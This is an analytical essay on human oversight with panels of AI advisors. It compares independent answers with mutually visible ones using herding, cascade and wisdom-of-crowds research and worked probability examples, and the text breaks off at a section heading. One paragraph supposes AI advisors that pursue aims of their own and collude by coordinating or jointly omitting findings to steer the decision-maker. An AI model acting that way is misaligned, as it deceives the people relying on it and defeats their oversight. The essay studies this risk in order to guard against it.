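# Independent or Mutually Visible AI Advisors in Human Decision Oversight

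## One person, several AI advisors, and what each can see

A person who has to approve, reject or correct something can first put the same question to two or more AI models, which together form an advisor panel. The models can answer separately, or they can read and respond to one another's answers before the person decides. Software companies sell both arrangements, and it is not obvious which one brings the person closer to the truth.

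Suppose an official must decide whether a contractor's safety report is sound. The official has three AI advisors whose errors are independent, and each is right 70% of the time, whether or not the report is sound. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so they agree 37% of the time, and when they agree they are right about 93% of the time. In the other 63% of cases they split two to one, and the majority is right 70% of the time, which is no better than asking a single advisor. Overall, an official who always follows the majority is right in 78.4% of cases.

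If two of the advisors copy the third, the official always sees three matching answers, and they are right 70% of the time. The screen looks the same as it did when the advisors answered independently and their unanimous answers were right 93% of the time.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, distinguish two vantage points. A system that holds the correct answers can score the panel against them, while the user has only the verdicts. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a majority of independent, better-than-chance voters becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. They calculate that with 14 independent advisors, each right 70% of the time, an eight-to-six majority is right 84.5% of the time. Three such advisors who agree are therefore better evidence than fourteen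 who split eight to six, but only if the advisors are independent. They can easily lose that independence under mutual visibility, where advisors can read one another's answers or reasons before giving their final answer. But mutual visibility could also let an advisor who noticed a forged inspection date alert two who missed it.

### The judge-advisor system

*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, now a standard set-up in psychology for studying advice. In it, one person receives advice but makes the final decision alone, as the official does. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that earlier research explained little about people who take advice but bear sole responsibility for the decision, because studies of groups mostly dealt with equals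 who decide together and studies of individuals left other people out.

A trial has three steps. The person gives a first judgement, receives the advice, and gives a final judgement. The first judgement is there so that researchers can measure how far the advice moved the person. For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

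Say the official also has to estimate how many hours of repair work the site needs. The official's first estimate is 100, an advisor answers 200, and the official settles on 140. The weight of advice is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4. A value of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and 1 means the official adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It is negative if the official moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if the official overshoots it.

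Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, note that experimenters often compare people's final estimates with a benchmark such as equal weighting. With one advisor, equal weighting puts a weight of 0.5 on the advice, which gives a final estimate of 150 hours in the example. With three advisors, it puts a weight of 0.75 on the panel's average, because the official's own estimate is one of four. People usually give advice less weight than the benchmark. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that they put more weight on their own opinion than on the advisor's.

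One possible explanation for this is anchoring, which means being pulled towards a value or answer just because it was seen first. The official's own 100 could be the anchor. However, Treffenstädt reports that studies comparing the explanations have favoured two others, namely that people know their own reasons better than an advisor's and that they overrate their own judgement. Anchoring is still a concern for panels, because the first advisor to answer supplies a value that everyone after it sees.

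The official's main decision, "sound or unsound", is a yes-or-no choice, so the formula does not apply to it. For such choices, researchers count how often people switch their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran an experiment close to the official's situation. Their 348 participants in Japan each made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. Each participant predicted, saw the advice of one, three or five AI advisors one after another, and predicted again. The advisors were small statistical models (decision trees), each right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, and a language model turned their reasoning into readable explanations. Before any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average.

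Tsuchiya and Baba also separated useful switches from harmful ones. They recorded how often people with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer kept it against wrong advice. A low rate on the first measure indicates underreliance, and a low rate on the second indicates overreliance. An arrangement of advisors can easily raise one rate and lower the other, so an overseer can learn very little from a single figure for "influence".

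In many judge-advisor experiments, Treffenstädt points out, the advisor is a series of computer-generated numbers or a set of answers from an earlier study, so it cannot react to the judge. Such advisors cannot react to one another either. Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees had no access to each other's predictions. This research therefore offers much on how people use separate advisors, but evidence on advisors who talk to each other has to come largely from elsewhere. The typical participant, according to Kämmer and colleagues' review of 143 studies, also decides within minutes, on advice from anonymous strangers, for a small payment. An official who signs off a building site has more to lose and may know from experience which advisor tends to be careless.

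### What it means for advisors to see each other

"The advisors can see each other" hides several separate choices.

Mutually visible advisors might see each other's bare verdicts, the reasons behind them, a stated confidence, or the name of the model that produced each verdict. Even a count of earlier choices can influence them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had AI models recommend songs from titles and lyrics, either alone or with a running count of earlier recommendations. The models exchanged no messages, but the counts alone pulled the choices of all 13 models away from what they chose in isolation. Sorting the titles by popularity pulled the choices of 12 of the 13 further. Because songs have no correct answer, this is evidence that the counts shift models' choices, but it doesn't show whether they shift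 them towards error.

An advisor that reads only that "two others judged the report sound" can only add up votes, but if it reads a reason, such as "page 14 cites an inspection dated before the crane arrived", it can check page 14.

Another choice is when the advisors see each other's answers. They may answer in turn, each reading the answers before it. They may all answer at once and then read everything. Or each may record a private first answer, given before it has seen any other advisor's. Answering in turn can lead to herding, where advisors follow earlier answers instead of their own information. The idea comes from economic theories of the early 1990s, and Hashemi and colleagues apply it to language models.

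Herding can be rational. Suppose sound and unsound reports are equally common, and each of the official's three advisors is right 70% of the time on its own. They answer in turn and see only the earlier verdicts. The first two answer "sound". The third has read the report and thinks it unsound, but two equally reliable verdicts outweigh its own, so it does best to answer "sound" too. If a second advisor who disagrees with the first sticks to its own reading, the third advisor's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%. The majority is also right 78.4% of the time, the same as when the advisors answer separately.

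When the advisors can see each other's answers, their disagreement gives the official less warning of a wrong verdict. They are unanimous in 58% of cases instead of 37%, and a unanimous panel is right 84.5% of the time instead of 93%. If the official sends an inspector whenever the advisors split, a wrong verdict goes uninspected in 9% of cases, compared with 2.7% when the advisors answer separately. The official also pays for fewer inspections, 42 per hundred cases instead of 63. This trade might be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about cost, but it looks like a bad one for oversight of a safety report.

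It also matters when the person sees the advice. Usually the human decides after reading the AI's output, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) objects that this leaves the human to sort accurate advice from inaccurate. It proposes instead that the human and the AI each make an initial decision independently, and that a human approve the final choice. An official who reads the three advisors' verdicts before opening the safety report loses that independence, even if the advisors worked separately.

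Systems also differ in whether the person sees the advisors' first answers or only the final ones. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, announced two features of Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, that differ in this way. According to Microsoft, Council runs an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model on the same question at the same time, keeps each model's full standalone report, and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge, so the user can see when the models disagreed. With Critique, Microsoft says, GPT writes a draft and Claude checks and improves it before the user receives a single report.

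According to the announcement, Critique scored 2.58 points higher in factual accuracy than a single model on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. This result supports choosing Critique over a single model, but not over Council, for which the announcement gives no score. Council has its own weakness, since a third model writes the summary, and a hurried user who reads only the summary is relying on that model's account of the disagreement.

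Sasahara and colleagues propose testing several ways of presenting a panel: the individual verdicts, the verdicts with the vote margin and a confidence estimate, or one reconciled answer with the full panel available to anyone who wants it. They would also keep a minority warning visible if it points to a serious risk, which seems plainly right for a safety report.

### Three arrangements

These choices combine in many ways, but the dispute is mostly about three arrangements.

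In the first arrangement, the advisors answer separately. Its defenders hold that three answers count as three pieces of evidence only if no advisor has read the others' answers, and that disagreement among the advisors is a warning the official needs to see. If their reasons conflict, the official can compare them directly.

In an open exchange, the advisors read and respond to one another from the start, and the official hears from them afterwards. The argument for this is that one advisor can catch an error or supply a fact that the others missed. On this view, a busy official is better off with one answer that the advisors have already challenged than with three unchallenged ones.

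In the remaining arrangement, the advisors first answer privately, then exchange reasons and revise, as human experts do in the Delphi method. Supporters of this arrangement want each advisor to commit to an answer before reading the others, so that the first answers are kept as evidence. They want the exchange so that a mistake one advisor can see is not left uncorrected just to preserve independence.

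Working systems can mix these arrangements. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program called LLM Council. VentureBeat reports that four models answer in parallel, and each then evaluates the others' responses without knowing which model wrote them. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes Karpathy's description, in which the models "review and rank each other's work" and a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. The models answer privately before seeing each other's work, but they then rank the answers instead of revising their own, and one model writes the final response before the human decides.

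### Where the positions part

The value of either arrangement depends largely on how similar the models' errors already are. If all three advisors tend to miss the same kind of forged certificate, keeping them apart does not make their errors independent. Letting them confer does not help either, because none is likely to notice what the others missed. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisors would. If the official's advisors were independent, they would split in 63% of cases. A rate of 30% could mean that they share mistakes, but it could also mean that many of the reports are easy or that the advisors differ in accuracy. One has to rule out those two explanations before concluding that the advisors share mistakes.

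The positions also disagree about what exchange does to answers. It may spread a correct answer from one advisor to the others, or it may spread a confident mistake just as well. The case for exchange depends on it correcting more answers than it corrupts, by enough to make up for the lost warning. Whether it does has to be tested, and the result could easily differ between a question with a checkable proof and a judgement about whether a contractor's paperwork looks honest.

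In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task with three advisors, participants whose first answer differed from the majority's switched 84% of the time when the advisors were unanimous and 44% when they were split. Those advisors had answered separately, so some extra deference was reasonable. The danger is that an official will defer just as much to three answers that match because two advisors gave way to the third. Mutual visibility would do much less harm if people properly discounted such agreement.

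The advisors so far have been honest, if fallible, but they may instead have aims of their own. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an advisor that uses its recommendation to shift the person's decision towards the advisor's own objective. Several such advisors could collude by coordinating their reports to serve an aim that the person does not share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion generally as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and makes the common distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not. It adds that it may be hard to attribute an intent to collude to simple AI systems. Keeping the official's advisors apart removes the obvious channel for explicit collusion, but three models with the same slant from training could still each leave out page 14 without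 communicating.

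## The case for keeping advisors apart

The argument for keeping the official's advisors apart runs in four steps:

1. Several answers beat one answer only to the extent that the advisors make different mistakes.
2. Advisors who read one another's answers tend to end up making the same mistakes.
3. An official who sees only the final answers cannot tell advisors who each found the truth from advisors who followed one another.
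4. The official can pass separate answers round later, but answers given after an exchange no longer show what each advisor found alone.

If all of this holds, the official should keep the advisors apart unless an exchange would improve each of them enough to make up for the lost independence. Step 1 is pure arithmetic, but the other steps depend on how advisors and officials behave, and much of the evidence comes from groups of people.

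### What shared mistakes cost

In the first case, the repair estimate, the official takes the plain average of n advisors' estimates. Suppose each advisor misses the true number of hours by a random error that averages zero over many reports and has variance (average square) σ². For estimates, the error correlation r is the degree to which two advisors miss in the same direction on the same reports.

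To find the variance of that average, add up the errors before dividing. The variance of a sum is each advisor's own variance plus the covariance of every ordered pair of advisors. The n advisors contribute nσ², and the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contribute rσ² each. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

An average of m fully independent advisors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of advisors, which is how many independent advisors the correlated panel is worth:

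effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For five advisors whose individual estimates have a standard deviation of 40 hours around the truth, the results are:

| Error correlation | Effective number of advisors | Standard deviation of the average | Effective number with unlimited advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 18 hours | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 27 hours | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 33 hours | 1.7 |

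The last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, an official who consults a thousand advisors has the equivalent of fewer than two independent ones.

Letting five advisors confer may lower σ², because each of them learns something, but it is also likely to raise r. By the formula, if r rises from 0 to 0.6, each advisor's error variance must fall by 71% for the group to be as accurate as before. If r rises from 0.3 to 0.6, a fall of 35% is enough. Separation therefore helps less when advisors already resemble each other, and AI models trained on much the same text may well have an r some way above zero before they confer.

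Independence also does not correct a bias that all the advisors share. If they all work from an outdated price list and estimate 30 hours too low, their average is also 30 hours too low. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) likewise notes that diversity cannot help a crowd if everyone is ignorant of the matter or if opinions are varied but heavily skewed.

Independence also helps when advisors give a verdict, as with the safety report in the opening example. A majority of three independent advisors was right 78.4% of the time. When all three agreed, they were right 93% of the time if they were independent, and 70% of the time if two had copied the first.

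Those last two figures assume that sound and unsound reports are equally common, but odds can be used to extend the calculation to other cases. An advisor who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to answer "unsound" when the report is unsound as when it is sound. Three independent verdicts of "unsound" therefore multiply the odds that the report is unsound by (7/3)³, or about 12.7. One verdict and two copies multiply those odds by only 7/3, because the copies would have matched the first verdict whether or not it was right.

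The gap grows when the verdict is surprising. If only one report in ten is unsound, three independent verdicts of "unsound" make it 59% likely that the report is unsound, whereas one verdict and two copies make it 21% likely. An official who closed the site based on the copied verdicts would be wrong about four times in five.

Merely suspecting copying does not help much either, because a busy official is unlikely to calculate how much it weakens a unanimous verdict. With even odds again, suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that two advisors copied the first. Copied panels always agree and independent ones agree only 37% of the time, so agreement raises the chance of copying to 73%. The unanimous verdict is then right 76% of the time, much closer to the 70% for a copied panel than to the 93% for an independent one.

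### How advisors come to share mistakes

The official's third advisor had good reason to follow the first two, but the same reasoning can lead a long line of advisors to the wrong answer. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Shared prior information slightly favours A, and each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. The first person has a tip for A and goes there. The second has a tip for B but can infer the first person's tip from their choice. The two tips cancel out, so the second person relies on the shared information and also goes to A. Since the second person would have chosen A with either tip, the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same situation as the second. Everyone ends up at A, even if all the tips combined would make it almost certain that B is better.

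Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a queue goes wrong. They call it an informational cascade when a person's choice no longer depends on that person's own information. Their model fits the official's advisors if these answer in turn, see only earlier verdicts, and start from even odds:

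- The first advisor reports its own reading, which is right 70% of the time.
- The second advisor does the same if its reading matches the first verdict. If it doesn't, the evidence is balanced and the second advisor picks at random.
- If the first two verdicts match, the third advisor follows them whatever it has read, and so does everyone after it. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third advisor is in the position of the first.

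The first two readings are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and in conflict the remaining 42%. When they conflict, the coin flip makes the second advisor match the first in half of the cases, which adds 10.5 percentage points each to the correct and wrong cascades. After two advisors there is therefore a correct cascade 59.5% of the time, a wrong cascade 19.5% of the time, and no cascade 21% of the time, in which case the process starts again with the next pair. After ten advisors almost every queue has settled, about 75% of them on the right verdict and 25% on the wrong one, and further advisors change nothing.

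A majority of three independent advisors is right 78.4% of the time, which is better than an unlimited sequence of equally good advisors who can each see the earlier verdicts. A majority of eleven independent advisors would be right 92% of the time.

Settling ties by coin flip makes the queue somewhat less accurate than it could be. If a second advisor who disagrees always reports its own reading, the queue settles on the right verdict 84.5% of the time, about as often as five independent advisors do. More accurate advisors reduce the problem but don't remove it. With advisors who are right 90% of the time and coin-flip ties, the queue still settles on the wrong verdict 6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a majority of three independent advisors. According to *Optimising Collective Accuracy Among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition* (Mann, 2022), rational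 agents who treat earlier choices as information make strongly correlated choices, and those correlations undermine Condorcet's jury theorem.

This argument applies only partly to advisors who exchange reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their queue with one in which everybody can see the earlier people's private information as well as their choices. In that queue, an advisor who goes along with the majority still adds its own reading to the common pool, and enough contrary readings will eventually reverse the majority. An advisor that answers "sound, like the others, although the date on page 14 bothers me" has passed on its doubt while agreeing. Bikhchandani and colleagues also stress that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information. One better-informed person, or one new public fact, can overturn a long run of agreement. In a later review, *Information Cascades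 and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) allow for both results, since watching others can pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether. The models therefore give a strong reason to hide advisors' bare verdicts from one another, but a much weaker one to hide their reasons.

### People who see each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve, for numerical estimates on six questions. The students would know only rough answers to these questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006 (198). They sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and no information about the others'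 estimates on the remaining two. The researchers paid them for getting close to the truth, but not for agreeing.

Seeing the others' estimates sharply reduced the spread within a group without significantly reducing the group's error. It also left the true value nearer the edge of the group's range. A range built outwards from the middle estimate had to extend about one person further on each side to enclose the true value than in groups that didn't see each other's estimates. Meanwhile, the students grew more confident. Lorenz and colleagues point out that a person or government taking expert advice may gain confidence from estimates that cluster tightly around a wrong value.

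An identity that they use, the diversity prediction theorem, explains how the spread can shrink while the group gets no better:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the site needs 100 hours of repairs and three advisors separately estimate 70, 100 and 145. Their average is 105, so its squared error is 25. This equals the average of the individual squared errors, 975, minus the variance of the estimates, 950. Now suppose the advisors confer and settle on 103, 105 and 107. The average is still 105, and the individual estimates are much more accurate overall, with an average squared error of about 28. But the range the official sees has narrowed from 70–145, which included the true figure, to 103–107, which does not.

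The data give several reasons not to read too much into this experiment. The plain average was poor even when the estimates were independent. The students' first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, against a true value of 184, because a few guesses were wildly high. Lorenz and colleagues found a wise crowd only when they used the geometric mean, which gave 132, so an official with separate estimates still needs a sensible way to combine them. The groups' error also fell slightly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to luck in the choice of questions, since the inflated averages pulled up estimates that were mostly too low. The harm was also milder on easier questions.

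For yes-or-no answers, the closest test is *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021). Laboratory groups of 10 to 14 people (EUI, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, 2020) answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, such as which of two shapes was larger. In one condition people answered in turn and saw how often earlier participants had chosen each answer, while in the other they saw no earlier answers. On the 25 questions that people answering alone usually got right, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases when earlier answers were hidden and in 160 of 200 when they were visible. Majorities were correct more often with hidden answers in seven of the eight sessions, and the other session was a tie.

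Yet individual answers improved at the same time, as the Frey and van de Rijt model had predicted. Someone who is unsure benefits from following the count, but a few early mistakes can then mislead the whole group. This is a problem for anyone who tests AI advisors one at a time, because mutual visibility could raise every advisor's score while making the panel's majority answer less accurate.

Frey and van de Rijt also tested groups of 100 online. Long queues eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities showed no tendency to correct themselves on difficult ones.

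Their appendix reports an exception for questions that most people get wrong when answering alone. On these, the large online groups reached a correct majority 30% of the time when they could see earlier answers and 9% when they couldn't. The laboratory groups showed the same pattern on only five questions, with weaker statistical support. Taking a majority of independent advisors also lowers accuracy when each advisor is usually wrong. If three independent advisors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. Keeping advisors apart protects the majority's accuracy only on the kind of question that the advisors usually get right, so the official needs some record of how they do on reports like this one.

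### Two readers of one mammogram

Breast screening is closer to the official's job than guessing murder rates is. Many European programmes have two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Only some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second ("blinded" reading).

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. They estimate that when the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% of the time if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second reader wanted one about 2.3% of the time either way. Second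 readers seem to have copied the first reader's decision only when it was to recall.

In these centres, a third reader or a group arbitrates when the first two readers disagree, so if the second reader copies the first's decision to recall a woman, her case skips arbitration. After arbitration, 22.1% of the recalled women had cancer where reading was blinded, compared with 20.6% where it was not. Both practices caught between 82% and 83% of cancers, so the benefit of blinding was fewer false alarms.

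Some of that benefit may not come from blinding. Cooper and colleagues didn't assign centres at random, and first readers also recalled slightly fewer women in the blinded condition (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to copy. Blinded centres may have had more experienced readers or different patients, although recall was also lower with blinding within the six centres that used both practices.

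A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), whose figures Cooper and colleagues report, found that blinded double reading had a different benefit, catching 83.1% of cancers against 75.5% for unblinded reading. Blinded reading also led to more recalls (3.3% of women against 2.9%) and more false alarms (2.6% against 2.2%). The programme had no arbitration, and every woman on whom the readers disagreed was due for a recall, so extra disagreements led directly to extra recalls, some of which found cancers.

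The same precaution increased sensitivity in one country and reduced false alarms in the other, most likely because they handled disagreements differently. The official also has to choose how to handle disagreements. Sending an inspector whenever the advisors disagree would resemble the Dutch rule, and asking a new reviewer to decide would resemble the English one. An official who simply follows the majority loses much of the benefit of keeping the advisors separate.

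### When influence helps

In an experiment published in 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola challenged the general claim that influence ruins a crowd's judgement. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes how they recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks, such as estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone first gave a private estimate. The experimental groups were networks of 40 people, who then saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and revised their own, twice. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of connections, while one randomly chosen person in each centralised network had far more than anyone else.

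In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as Lorenz and colleagues would have expected. But the average individual's error also fell, by 23%, as did the error of the group's median, by 12%, and of its mean, by 10%. Control groups that revised without seeing anyone else's estimates showed no significant improvement in either. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect gains of this size.

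The explanation offered is that people who started out closer to the truth revised less. The model behind it is simple:

new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of the estimates one can see

Here a is the weight that an advisor keeps on its original answer. In the earlier example, three advisors estimated 70, 100 and 145 hours when the truth was 100. If they all use a = 0.5, their average stays at 105. If the accurate advisor uses a = 0.9 while the others stay at 0.5, the average moves to 104. If the advisor who said 145 uses 0.9 instead, it moves to 113. The exchange improves the panel's average only if the more accurate advisors are also more stubborn. This was modestly true of Becker's participants, but it is not a safe assumption for AI models, which can be fluent and firm about a wrong answer.

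Centralised networks showed no reliable gain. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and of Becker, with 2,885 participants, and found that equal influence isn't always best. Equal influence did better when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle. When a few were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a few wild guesses badly distort a plain average and a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of them. This is a weak reason for an official to let advisors confer, because taking the median of separate estimates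 also reduces the effect of a wild guess while keeping the advisors independent.

Becker's experiment makes it hard to maintain that influence always makes a group worse. But he and his colleagues tested a careful kind of influence, in which everyone answered privately before seeing anything from the others and nobody's answer came first. Advisors who answer in turn are more like the centralised network, with the first advisor at the centre. The groups in the experiment were also much larger than a panel of three, and Becker's simulations suggest that the effects of influence get stronger as groups grow.

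He found that the error in the mean fell by 10% while the spread fell by 43%. That trade looks attractive to an official who only needs a number for the repair budget. It looks worse to one who uses the spread to decide when to send an inspector, unless the first estimates stay on record. A radiologist cannot unsee a colleague's decision, but an official can ask AI advisors the same question again in a fresh session. An exchange that came too early can therefore be undone with some money and time, if somebody thinks to ask again before the official signs.

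## The case for letting advisors answer each other

Those who favor separation treat an advisor's verdict like a thermometer reading, which contains some error that averaging can reduce. Defenders of exchange object that an advisor also has facts and reasons, most of which its verdict leaves out. On this view, an official who counts three verdicts loses the most valuable part of the advice. If the advisors can answer each other, a good argument can prevail over a majority, as these defenders think it should.

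The case for letting advisors answer each other is that they can share facts that only one of them has, correct mistakes that another advisor can demonstrate, and expose misleading claims by rebutting them. These three mechanisms need different conditions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Facts that only one advisor has

In a hidden profile, each group member's share of the facts favours the wrong option, although all the facts together favour the right one. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example with three people and eleven equally convincing facts. In the version below, the official's three advisors hold the eleven facts, of which seven (u1 to u7) suggest that the safety report is unsound and four (s1 to s4) suggest that it is sound.

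| | Facts for "unsound" | Facts for "sound" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor 1 | u1, u2, u3 | s1, s2, s3, s4 | sound |
| Advisor 2 | u1, u4, u5 | s1, s2, s3, s4 | sound |
| Advisor 3 | u1, u6, u7 | s1, s2, s3, s4 | sound |
| All facts pooled | u1 to u7 | s1 to s4 | unsound |

No vote over the separate answers can recover the right verdict. At another site, all three advisors might have the same seven facts, u1 to u3 and s1 to s4, with nothing else to find. Each again counts four against three and answers "sound" with the same confidence, but this time "sound" is right. The official sees the same answers at both sites, so any rule that uses only verdicts and confidence must get one site wrong. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* has a similar example with a criminal suspect, in which giving more weight to confident votes still convicts the wrong person.

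The official can avoid this problem in two ways while keeping the advisors independent. The first is to give every advisor the whole file, which removes the hidden profile if they all read it properly. The second is to ask each advisor for its facts as well as its verdict and merge the lists, though this is much harder with eleven hundred facts than with eleven. The argument for pooling is therefore strongest when the advisors search different databases, or when the material is too long for any one of them (or the official) to take in.

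Stasser and Titus also tested whether people pool their facts when they can talk to each other. Students read about three candidates for student president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read about only two of A's eight attractive attributes, although the four students together had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had warned the students that others might have information they lacked. In the groups where the students' partial information favoured candidate B, discussion raised B's support from 61% of members to 75%.

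One reason is that a fact known to everyone has more chances to come up. Suppose each of the official's three advisors has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact it has. A fact that all three have will then come up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one has. On average, the discussion will contain 2.6 facts for "sound" and 2.5 for "unsound", even though the advisors together have four for "sound" and seven for "unsound". Stasser and Titus add that people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which would tilt the discussion further.

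Later research has confirmed the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split among members than when everyone had all of it. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies and found that teams share less when members know different things, which is when they have most to gain from sharing. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of AI models fail in many of the same ways.

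None of this refutes the argument for pooling. In Winquist and Larson's (1998) experiment, *Information pooling*, groups of three spent more of their discussion on the facts they all had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Unshared facts help if they are discussed, so the official has to make sure that they are. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found more sharing in structured discussions, for example where members were told to go through all their information before deciding. Appointing a devil's advocate may help too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with one chose better than groups that discussed freely, although the advantage may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. With AI advisors, an even simpler remedy is to make each one list every relevant fact before any of them argues for a verdict. In the example above,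 that raises the 30% to nearly 100%.

### Mistakes that one advisor can demonstrate

Sometimes all the advisors have the same facts and one has reasoned better. Whether it can persuade the others depends a lot on the question. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, such as an arithmetic problem, from matters of judgement, on which a group can only reach a consensus. As Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch summarise Laughlin's conditions, the group needs enough information to solve the problem, the members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the members who are right need the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

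The forged inspection date on page 14 meets these conditions, because the other advisors can check it against the crane's delivery record. If the question is whether the contractor seems honest, an advisor who is a better judge of people has no comparable evidence for the others to check.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose again that three independent advisors are each right 70% of the time. One advisor is right and two are wrong in 18.9% of cases, and one is wrong and two are right in 44.1%. Let c be the probability that a lone right advisor converts the other two, and w the probability that a lone wrong advisor does. If nothing else changes and the official follows the majority after the exchange:

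accuracy = 78.4% + 18.9% × c − 44.1% × w

If the right answer always wins (c = 1 and w = 0), the panel is right 97.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a vote over separate answers. But lone wrong advisors are more common than lone right ones, so the exchange beats the vote only if c is more than 7/3 times w. In general, c must be more than p / (1 − p) times w, where p is each advisor's accuracy. If advisors are right 90% of the time, a lone right advisor must be more than nine times as persuasive as a lone wrong one.

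The requirement is much easier to meet with weaker advisors. If each is right only 40% of the time, the ratio has to exceed only 2/3, and a panel that always adopts the right answer when at least one advisor has it is right 78.4% of the time, against 35% for a majority vote. Exchange is therefore most attractive on hard questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them. These include many mathematical problems and some fraud cases.

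On matters of judgement, lone dissenters rarely win. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 25 groups began with three members for one candidate and one for another, and the lone member's candidate won in none of them. In the seven groups that chose candidate A even though information was split among the members, at least two of the four had preferred A before the discussion. A single advisor that correctly distrusts a contractor could easily lose in the same way, and after the exchange the official would see three matching verdicts.

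Believing that there is an answer to find may help the group. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992) tested this with a murder mystery, telling some groups that they had enough evidence to solve the case and others that they did not. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch cite it among studies in which tasks with a demonstrably correct answer led groups to process information more deeply. In their own analysis, demonstrability and information sharing had a correlation of 0.45, though this was based on only five studies. An official might therefore do better to ask "Which entries in this report contradict the records?" than "Is this report trustworthy?"

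AI advisors complicate Laughlin's conditions because a language model can produce what looks like a demonstration of a false answer, which raises w. The official should count an answer as demonstrable only if someone can check the steps against the records or by calculation, however convincing the other advisors found the explanation.

### Discussing in small groups, then averaging

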